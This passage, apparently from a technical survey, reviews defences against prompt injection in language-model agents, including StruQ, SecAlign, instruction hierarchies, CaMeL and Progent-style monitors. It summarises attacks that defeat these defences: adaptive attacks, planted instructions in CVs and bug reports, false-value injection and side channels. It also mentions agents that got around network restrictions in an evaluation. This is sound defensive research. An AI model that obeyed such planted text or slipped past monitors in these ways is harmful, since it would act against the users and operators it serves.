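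*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two more examples: learning to use a programming interface from its documentation and following links on a web page. Applying any rule to such cases would require finding the new instructions in the data before deciding which of them the agent should follow.

The paper compares this with how web browsers run scripts from other sites. A browser can usually identify the address each script came from, and the page's owner can list the allowed sources and restrict what embedded content can do. An agent often can't determine where an instruction came from, and the user may not have known when making the request which instructions the agent would encounter.

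Untrusted text can also mislead a model without instructing it. According to the paper, hostile data may corrupt an agent's work even if the agent follows no outside instruction, for example through the arguments of a tool call. Barach describes a study of about 200,000 real job applications, roughly 1% of which contained hidden instructions. It also found that invented qualifications could be more reliable than planted instructions, since many screening systems extract facts from a CV before scoring it. A perfect marker would correctly label an invented degree as data, but the applicant would still get the higher score.

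## Training models to treat marked text as data

How much a role marker affects a model's behavior depends on the model's training. Since 2024, several research teams have tried to strengthen that effect. Some fine-tune a model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct response is to ignore it. Others change the numbers that represent each token of data, so that the model doesn't depend on a marker that may be thousands of tokens back.

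### Reserved delimiters and paired answers

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes an interface for language models that takes the instruction and the data as separate inputs, as prepared statements do for databases. The model still reads one sequence, so a program in front of it joins the two inputs, with delimiters made of reserved tokens between them.

This front end also deletes any text in the data that matches a delimiter. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one string can join the characters on either side into a new delimiter. It also removes double hash signs, since they resemble the delimiters. Many documents mark headings with double hashes, so the filter alters some harmless text.

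The team then fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Half of the training examples were ordinary. In the rest, wherever an example included data, the team added an unrelated instruction to that data, sometimes with imitation delimiters, and kept the original answer as the target. Before this training, the best hand-written attack succeeded 96% of the time on each model. Afterwards, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and the quality of ordinary answers barely changed. But attacks that a program optimised against the model still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

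Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed this gap on StruQ's training objective. StruQ makes the right answer more likely, but a model has so many possible answers that this does little to make a particular wrong one less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In the paper's example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data says the function should determine whether a number is prime but also contains the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. A program builds each pair from two examples in an existing dataset, so nobody has to write attacks or grade answers.

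The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where r is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. Before training, both values of r are 0 and the loss is about 0.69. It approaches 0 as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less so.

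SecAlign reduced the success of hand-written attacks to zero. The strongest optimised attacks succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% with StruQ. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a later attack on these defences, notes that SecAlign keeps StruQ's delimiters and filter, so the improvement came from the training. Some of the same researchers later built Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model with the defence built in.

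### Ranked roles

StruQ and SecAlign separate text into two kinds, but an agent reads at least three: the developer's, the user's and everyone else's. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks text by source, with system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own output, and tool results last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a developer sets up a car sales assistant, the model should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar.

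The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on both cases. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of the training. The model also wrongly refused more harmless requests on two test sets, one made up of requests written to look like attacks.

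This version of the hierarchy does not help with the README, whose installation steps the user wants the agent to follow. Wallace and colleagues assumed that every instruction in a web page or tool result conflicts with the user's wishes, and trained the model to ignore all such instructions. They listed this as something to refine, and expected powerful attacks to still work.

OpenAI adopted the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, and outside tests produced very different results. In the SecAlign team's comparison, one simple hand-written attack succeeded 1% of the time. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which existing attacks, without special adaptation, scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two benchmarks. A low success rate for one attack is therefore poor evidence that the model will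 resist others.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a finer ranking of five levels and penalises a violation more heavily when it overrides a higher level. But such training also makes labelling mistakes more dangerous because, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out, a model that has learned to trust a privileged label gives more influence to any text under it. If an application flattens its template, or a tokenizer lets untrusted text produce a system marker, a model with a well-trained hierarchy may follow that text more readily than a model without one.

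### A different vector for each token of data

A token ordinarily starts with the same vector whatever its source, so a model has to work out the source from context. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second vector to each token's usual one, using a different vector for each of four ranks of text. The model learns these four vectors during instruction tuning, along with its other parameters.

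In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) used a fixed rotation instead. Their method splits the numbers in each data token's vector into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. Rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the distances between them, so words with similar meanings stay close together and the model can reuse most of what it has learned. The model still needs fine-tuning to learn to use the distinction. The team fine-tuned on 51,800 ordinary examples and included no attacks, to isolate the effect of the new architecture.

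The separation score described earlier compares a model's response to the same instruction in the prompt and in the data. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the same models with delimiters and an explanatory prompt. Attack success fell on every benchmark, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one and from 45% to 36% on another. Segment embeddings made almost no difference in the same tests.

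The inseparability argument does not cover designs like ASIDE, because text in a document cannot change their labels. Yet more than a third of the attacks on the harder benchmark still worked, so a permanent label is not enough by itself to prevent injection.

### Protection that a developer can leave out

All of these methods change the model for everyone who uses it, including people whose data is trustworthy. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) left the model's weights unchanged and trained only five new vectors, about 20,000 numbers in total. A developer puts these vectors at the start of the input when it includes untrusted text and omits them otherwise. The ordinary delimiters still mark where the data begins, while the vectors change how the model processes everything that follows them.

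In the largest test, with 31,000 samples, hand-written attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on average, about the same rate as against models with retrained weights. The success rate of optimised attacks fell from 95.2% to 48.8%. The new vectors are about a hundred times larger than those of ordinary words, so a developer is unlikely to find a written warning that has the same effect.

| Method | What changes | What the training adjusts | Can a customer of a closed model apply it? |
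|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | delimiters and a filter in front of the model | all the weights | no |
| SecAlign | delimiters and a filter in front of the model | under 0.5% of the weights | no |
| Instruction hierarchy | nothing beyond the existing roles | the weights | no, but the provider may have done so |
| Segment embeddings | an extra vector for each token's rank | the extra vectors and the weights | no |
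| ASIDE | rotated vectors for data tokens | the weights | no |
| DefensiveTokens | five vectors before the input | those five vectors | only if the provider makes and releases them |

Anyone who runs an open model can use these methods if they have the skill and hardware. Customers of a closed model depend on the provider, but they can at least put text in the right role. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to keep their instructions in the system message and pass third-party text in a separate message.

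### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Early tests of these methods mostly used existing attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argued that such tests are weak evidence of security, because a real attacker can study the defence first. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Their programs proposed an attack, scored the result, and used the score to improve the next proposal. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

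Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Two of the twelve defences mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the attacks succeeded against both at least 98% of the time. The table shows most of the others.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
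|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks text in the prompt | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the data | above 95% |
| StruQ | delimiters, filter and fine-tuning | every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | training on paired answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | a separate detector screens the text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | a separate detector screens the text | 71% |
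| MELON | runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Meta SecAlign is the clearest test of whether a model can be trained to treat marked text as data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material an agent reads, fixed attacks against the model succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The model had learned to ignore the kinds of planted instructions in its training data, but an attacker who could search for other kinds found ones that worked.

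Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the changing model throughout training helped there. The SecAlign team had considered this but decided against it because the available attack programs were too slow, with one needing more than half an hour per example.

The percentages measure how often an attack worked after a long search, so 96% does not mean that 96% of single attempts succeed. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, with the detectors, access to confidence scores that a real product might hide. They chose these conditions to find out whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. The rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests followed each defence's original set-up.

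The defences might also have failed under conditions less generous to the attacker. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors, who had only limited feedback, collectively succeeded in all of them. In separate work, Narisetty and colleagues report that the attack in *May I have your Attention?* succeeded up to 85–95% of the time against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor. Its design relied on knowledge of the models' architecture.

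### Frontier models and repeated attempts

The companies that build the most capable models now publish how often injection attacks succeed against them in system cards, the safety and capability reports released with new models. These models resist injection much better than those in the early experiments did. But a single success rate can be misleading, because an attacker can usually try more than once.

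According to Narisetty and colleagues, in Anthropic's strongest published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. An attacker who would probably fail with a single email to such an agent is therefore more likely than not to succeed if they can send a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 38% of the time, and at least once in a hundred attempts 99% of the time. The reported figures are lower, probably because the model resisted almost every attempt in some test cases and failed quickly in others. Narisetty and colleagues describe the risk as climbing "toward certainty under repetition", which slightly overstates the results, since the model withstood a hundred attempts in 37% of cases. However, an attacker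 who can choose the target will look for the weaker cases.

Later models have done better in some settings, as these reports from 2026 show:

- **Claude Opus 4.6 (February).** VentureBeat reported that attacks failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts 78.6%. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%.
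- **Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June).** According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that analysed the system card, adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in tests with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.
- **GPT-5.6 (August).** TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gave a failure rate of about 0.05% for the Sol version when an automated attacker wrote the user's messages. Instructions hidden in material from tools succeeded 3.77% of the time.

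The companies ran different attacks in different environments, so these figures can't show whose model is safest. But they show that the setting matters as much as the model, since Opus 4.6 was never compromised in one environment and was usually compromised in another. GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted direct attacks better than indirect ones, which are the kind agents mostly encounter.

Most of the recent figures also come from the developers. Independent tests by Ye and colleagues had similar results, with most recent models resisting standard injections far better than a different style of attack.

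### Text that disappears from the data

A model can avoid following a planted instruction by ignoring the passage that contains it, but sometimes that is a mistake. If a user wants a memo translated into Spanish and the memo says "Reply in French", the translation should include that sentence in Spanish. A model that leaves it out has mistranslated the memo, but an ordinary security test would record a success because the model resisted the injection.

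*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that detects this. In one example, the model has to list every university in a document that contains a planted question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that follows the question answers "California". One that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The paper defines security as the share of cases in which the model doesn't follow the planted text, and fidelity as the share in which it doesn't ignore it.

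None of the 48 tested combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings scored highly on both measures. The 1,168 test cases covered translation, editing, extraction and counting.

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added defence | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
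| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.6% | 89.9% |

Larger models generally improved on one of the two measures, security and fidelity, and got worse on the other. More reasoning before the answer improved security by up to 12.6 points on average and left fidelity about the same.

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens achieved similar security in different ways. In cases where the undefended Llama 3.1 8B had followed the planted text, the model with SecAlign correctly treated that text as data 54% of the time and ignored it 37% of the time. With DefensiveTokens, the figures were 27% and 60%. SecAlign's fidelity score makes it look worse than it is, because although it drops more text than the undefended model, it handles the planted text correctly more often overall, in 67% of cases instead of 50%.

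Further training can recover part of the loss. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version on pairs that ranked treating the planted text as data above ignoring it, and ignoring it above following it. On editing tasks, which they had left out of this training, the share of cases handled correctly rose from 43% to 81%, and the model still followed the planted text less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the earlier training had unintentionally rewarded omission, since an answer that skipped the planted text always counted as correct.

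Some of the trade-off would remain with any model that is sometimes unsure. Suppose it puts the probability that a passage is an attack at α, and can only keep the passage or drop it. Dropping it costs less on average when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing a genuine passage and C_sec is the cost of following a planted one. If losing a sentence from a legal translation costs nine times as much as following a planted instruction, the translator should drop a passage only when an attack is more than 90% likely. For an agent that makes payments, with the costs reversed, the threshold is 10%. A provider that trains one model for both customers has to choose a threshold that is wrong for at least one of them.

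The same problem appeared when agents read tool results. In 252 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never made the tool call requested in the planted text, but they ignored the content of that text in 27% to 47% of cases. SecAlign's 70B version ignored it in 68%. All of these tests used fixed attacks, so the perfect security scores may not hold against adaptive ones. The fidelity losses can occur without an attacker, because ordinary emails and manuals contain many sentences that look like instructions.

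### A lower rate as one layer

Researchers who have broken these defences still see a use for some of them. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors worthwhile against unsophisticated attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues accept that defences inside the model have value as one layer among several. If a company's agents encountered 10,000 planted instructions like those in OpenAI's indirect test, a success rate of 3.77% would mean about 377 successful attacks, and cutting that rate to a tenth would leave about 38. Many attackers post one text widely and hope that some agent follows it, and a better-trained model prevents real harm from these attacks.

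The argument is weaker when an attacker wants to compromise a particular agent. The attacker needs only one success and can often rehearse on their own account with the same model, where the target's owner won't see the failures. If the same wording can get past two layers of defense, adding the second helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

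By contrast, once grep has read the end-of-options marker `--`, it treats every later string as an operand. A developer can confirm this by reading the code that parses the arguments. When such a marker fails, as in sudo, a developer can fix the mistake for every string of that kind. Researchers estimate a model's injection rate from a sample of attacks, and the rate may change with the next attack or the next version of the model. Further testing can make the estimate more precise for similar attacks, but it can't show how the model will respond to all text.

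How much a failure rate matters therefore depends on what the agent can do. A 1% chance of an answer in the wrong language is a nuisance if the agent only writes summaries, but at the same rate, an agent that can send a company's files to any address has a 1% chance of leaking them. Better training will not reduce that chance to zero, so the developer of such an agent needs a control that still works after the model has followed the wrong instruction.

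## Fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

One way to protect an agent is to decide what it will do before any model reads the untrusted text. Similarly, in an exec-style call, the developer's code sets the boundaries between arguments before the user's text fills one of the slots. In an agent, a model that has seen only the user's request can choose the actions and leave slots for values from emails, web pages or bug reports.

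### What a tool-call schema fixes

In early agents, the model requested a tool by writing a line of text in an agreed form, and ordinary software searched its output for that line. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) gives the example of a line beginning with `action:search_email`, followed by the search terms in brackets. Many companies have since built structured tool calls into their models. With these, the developer passes the model a description of each available function (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*).

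A description usually includes a schema, which lists the function's fields and the type of value each takes. The coding agent's search tool might have two fields, `text` and `folder`, both strings. Software can then reject a call that leaves out the folder or puts a number there. Any comma, quotation mark or tool name inside `text` remains part of that field's value, much as execve() keeps `lunch; date` as a single argument.

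A schema doesn't show whose instruction led to a call. Suppose the coding agent reads the customer's bug report and then calls `send_email` with a well-formed address and message. The developer may have asked for that email, or a sentence in the report may have prompted it. The call looks the same and fits the schema in either case.

An argument list has a similar gap, but on the command line, the developer's code normally chooses which program runs. In an ordinary agent, the model chooses both the function and its arguments after reading the stranger's text. Willison made a related point about the early format, that software can easily filter out tool syntax typed into an email, but the danger is an ordinary sentence that leads the model to write the call itself.

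### Two models and a controller

Willison's Dual LLM pattern keeps untrusted text away from the model that has tools. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, because Willison assumes it may follow a planted instruction at any time. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores the results.

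If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. It then requests a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model. The controller inserts the email's text into that request, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. Finally, the privileged model has the controller display `$VAR2`. The privileged model refers to the email only by its variable name and never reads it. A sentence in the email such as "Reply in French" may change the summary, but it can't cause a tool call.

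Willison lets the privileged model receive the quarantined model's answer only if software can check it completely, for example when the answer must be one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The pattern also trusts everything the user enters, including text that a stranger has tricked the user into pasting.

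### Committing to a plan

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six patterns of this kind. They share the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. Agents restricted in this way can no longer attempt arbitrary tasks.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then write one email to the manager's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add another email to the plan, but it can change the text of the planned one.

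A looser version fixes only which tools the agent may use. For a request to summarise emails, the model keeps the tool that reads them and gives up the one that sends them. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, their attacks succeeded only 7.5% of the time. The method is an allowlist of function names, and it has the same weakness as a sudoers rule that names a program but not its arguments. In 17% of the test cases, the tools the user's task required were also enough for the attacker's goal. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has committed to using `find` and `mv` to tidy some files. It might still follow a planted instruction to find private files and move them to a public network drive.

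Another pattern limits the output of the model that reads untrusted text. To collect this month's invoices, an agent can start a separate model for each file, ask whether the file is one of them, and accept only yes or no. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, as they could by forging one, but the file can't affect how the agent treats the others.

### CaMeL, step by step

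Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he learned of a flaw in the Dual LLM pattern from a Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans this correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and a planted instruction in the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the wrong address.

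The paper's own system, CaMeL, addresses this by turning the plan into a program and tracking the data that passes through it. Suppose the developer asks the coding agent, "Find the text that the latest bug report complains about in our code, and email the matches to the engineer named in the report." In CaMeL, the program might look like this:

```
report = get_latest_report()
text = query_quarantined_llm("Find the faulty text in [report]", output_schema=str)
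engineer = query_quarantined_llm("Find the engineer's address in [report]", output_schema=EmailStr)
matches = search_code(text=text, folder="src")
send_email(recipient=engineer, subject="Bug report", body=matches)
```

1. The privileged model writes the program from the developer's request alone, before the agent fetches the report. It uses a restricted version of Python, because language models already write Python well.
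2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, fetches the report and labels it with its source.
3. The quarantined model reads the report and returns `-v` and an email address. It can't call tools, and the interpreter accepts the second answer only if it has the form of an address.
4. The interpreter records that `text` and `engineer` came from the report, and that `matches` depends on `text` as well as on the code.
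5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might always allow a search but allow an email only to a trusted recipient. If the address belongs to a known colleague, the email goes out. Otherwise, the developer has to approve it.

The labels, called capabilities in the paper, can also record who may read a value. A policy could therefore stop the agent from sending private code to anyone outside the company, whatever address the report contains.

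If the customer had written "Reply in French" in the report, the quarantined model might have returned the wrong search text. But the program has no step that replies to the customer, and nothing in the report can add one. The `search_code` function still has to put the end-of-options marker before `-v`, because CaMeL controls which call the agent makes but not how grep parses the string.

The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model then sees the request but not the documents.

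### Results and costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the main benchmark for these designs, simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It has 74 tools, such as one that reads a calendar, and 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. Each of its 629 security cases pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal.

Debenedetti and colleagues measure how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. Short programs check the results, mostly by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards. The researchers avoid using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might mislead it too.

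According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. None of the injections that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so it cost nearly three times as much to run.

Scores for completing tasks during an attack need careful interpretation, because an agent can fail a task even when it ignores the injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* and later papers use a benchmark in which, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) documents, some injections overwrite information that the task requires. In one case, the agent has to pay a bill, but the injection has replaced the bill's details.

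Narisetty and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which is that researchers had tested CaMeL and similar systems mainly against fixed attacks. The same kind of test had made StruQ and other trained defences look strong. AgentDojo's creators had expected others to add adaptive attacks to it. CaMeL is probably harder to defeat than a trained model because the attacker has to work through calls that the program already contains, but the attacker can still try to change the values in those calls.

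### Wrong values in a correct plan

A wrong value in a planned call is the closest counterpart of argument injection in these designs. The value is still an address or an amount of money, as planned, whereas argument injection turns an operand into an option. A type check can't catch the wrong value, because a stranger's email address is as well-formed as Bob's.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, using a modified version of AgentDojo. They added 108 attacks in which a model mistakes untrusted text for trusted details, such as the name of an email's sender. The agent still does the user's task, but with information from the attacker. All the agents used GPT-5.2.

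| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Plan-then-execute (a system called IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with policies and strict tracking | 0% |

GPT-5.2 had learned to resist ordinary planted instructions, which succeeded only 0.2% of the time with no added defence. Fixing the plan helped only a little against attacks that supply false values, because these attacks don't change the plan. CaMeL without policies did better, but its quarantined model still extracted many false values.

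Because of a bug, the added policies barely helped against the remaining attacks, most of which they should have stopped. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a document, the software dropped the label that marked the value as untrusted, so the policies let it through. As with Git's markers, the rule was sound but worked only where the code applied it. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

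The strict version also tracks indirect influence. If a program emails the manager only when a customer's bug report describes the problem as urgent, the customer controls whether the email is sent, even though they supplied neither the address nor the message. Strict tracking therefore treats everything inside that branch as dependent on the report. It stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

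This loss is much larger than in the earlier AgentDojo results. The two tests used different models, and Choi and colleagues extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer as well as its tool calls. Still, 77% is too high an estimate of how useful an agent remains once it is also protected against wrong values.

A policy can avoid some of that loss by sending doubtful calls to the user for approval instead of refusing them. Willison worries that people who see many such requests will start approving all of them, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges this risk. Choi and colleagues found that user approval did not reliably stop their attacks on coding agents. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he finds this kind of work difficult.

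### What leaks around the policies

A side channel reveals information through a program's behaviour instead of through the values it sends. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone who sees it stop learns something about the file. Tracking that follows only direct copying and calculation will miss such leaks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's creators demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which involved errors.

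CaMeL also isn't designed to prevent misleading answers. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, one hotel's description may cause the quarantined model to choose that hotel every time. The user may then book the wrong hotel even though the agent took no forbidden action. Debenedetti and colleagues raised this example in 2024 as a weakness of any design that isolates the planner.

### Agents that give instructions to other agents

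Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, with one agent calling the others as tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that such a system can be insecure even if every agent uses CaMeL.

In one experiment, researchers built a system of three agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database, another sent messages, and an orchestrator directed both. A planted instruction in the database had no effect on the database agent or the orchestrator, which followed the programs their privileged models had written. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole sentence as its user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside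 address.

The orchestrator had in effect built a command string by pasting data into a line that the receiver would interpret. Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, resembles passing a list of arguments. Each call to another agent has one field for the instruction and another for named values, which the receiving agent's privileged model can refer to but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels, so policies can still apply in the second agent.

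Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, with 949 attacks per model, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The models differed widely. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The attacks were fixed, so the researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. They also ran CaMeL without policies, so the test provides little evidence about wrong values.

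On a separate benchmark of 112 multi-step jobs, however, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Even these results required the researchers to add a schema for every tool's output, as CaMeL's creators had also done. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles the output without seeing it. The researchers consider writing the schemas a modest job that a developer has to do only once for each set of tools.

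### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The customer's bug report might end with "the same text appears in the installer, please check there too". A program that searches only the folder `src` would miss the copy in the installer. The privileged model could allow for this by having the quarantined model list any other places the report mentions and then searching each of them, which would let the customer influence where the agent looks but not what it does there.

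Other tasks are harder to plan in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, in a case study of an agent that answers questions from a database, that a fixed plan prevents the model from looking at the first results and deciding whether it needs another query.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, which seem an even worse fit for a fixed plan because each click depends on what is visible. The privileged model writes a program with a branch for each situation it can predict. At each step, the program has a quarantined model describe the screen, checks whether a predicted condition holds, such as a cookie banner being visible, and chooses a branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half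 of each plan consisted of fallback steps that never ran.

The researchers report that this agent retained up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, and it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the protected agent solved 28%, which is closer to what users would get if they couldn't tell which of the five attempts had succeeded.

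The agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. A variant based on Fides, a related system that calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many, so writing the whole plan at once also saves tokens.

Untrusted content can still affect which planned branch the agent takes. For example, a misleading image or button might send the agent to a malicious website if the plan already includes a click at that step. Foerster and colleagues found that the additional checks they tried did not reliably prevent this. Policies also help less here than in AgentDojo. A call to `send_email` has a clear meaning that a rule can refer to, but a click at a given position on the screen could do almost anything.

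Foerster and colleagues defend fixed plans by arguing that many tasks only seem unpredictable. Routines such as closing a cookie banner or recovering from a failed click recur everywhere, so a developer can describe them to the planner once. A fixed plan also limits an attacker to the actions it contains, and a person can inspect it before it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of steps should depend on untrusted text. Better models should also help. When Foerster and colleagues paired the same planning method with three different screen-reading models, the results were within 3.3 percentage points of each other, and the researchers concluded that the quality of the planner matters most.

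These replies are convincing when the agent is unsure what it will find but the user knows what should happen in each case. They don't help with the README, where the untrusted file contains the steps. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem for these defences is tasks in which untrusted text must drive an important action, and note that the current answer is to ask the user to approve it. The developer could instead read the README and copy the necessary steps into the request. The privileged model could then write a sound plan, but the developer would already have done much of the work.

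## Rules on which tool calls are allowed and where their data came from

A fixed plan fails when the right action depends on text the agent has not yet read, such as the steps in a README. Another approach lets the model choose each action as it goes, while ordinary software checks every tool call before running it. This applies the idea of an allowlist to every kind of tool, including those that send mail or move money.

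### A checker outside the model

A reference monitor is software that checks each action against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 study by J. P. Anderson for the US Air Force. The monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, it sits between the model and the tools. A planted instruction may lead the model to try to send a private file to a stranger, but the monitor only compares the resulting tool call with its rules, so the instruction's wording has no effect on it.

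Checking every action is hard because a monitor has to cover indirect routes as well as the agent's own tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions through a shared service and compromised systems at Hugging Face.

The policy should follow the principle of least privilege and give a component only the permissions its task requires. A phone app's developer can list these once because the app does a fixed job, but an agent's job changes with every request. If the user asks the agent to email Priya an update, it has to send mail. If the user asks for a summary of unread messages, an attempt to send mail suggests that something has gone wrong. A single policy covering both requests would have to allow sending mail, so it would not block that attempt.

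### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor whose rules can differ for each task. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. Suppose a developer asks the coding agent to search for "-v" and email the matches to Priya or Tom, and gives both addresses. Leaving out the part that sets an error message, the rule for mail would be:

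```
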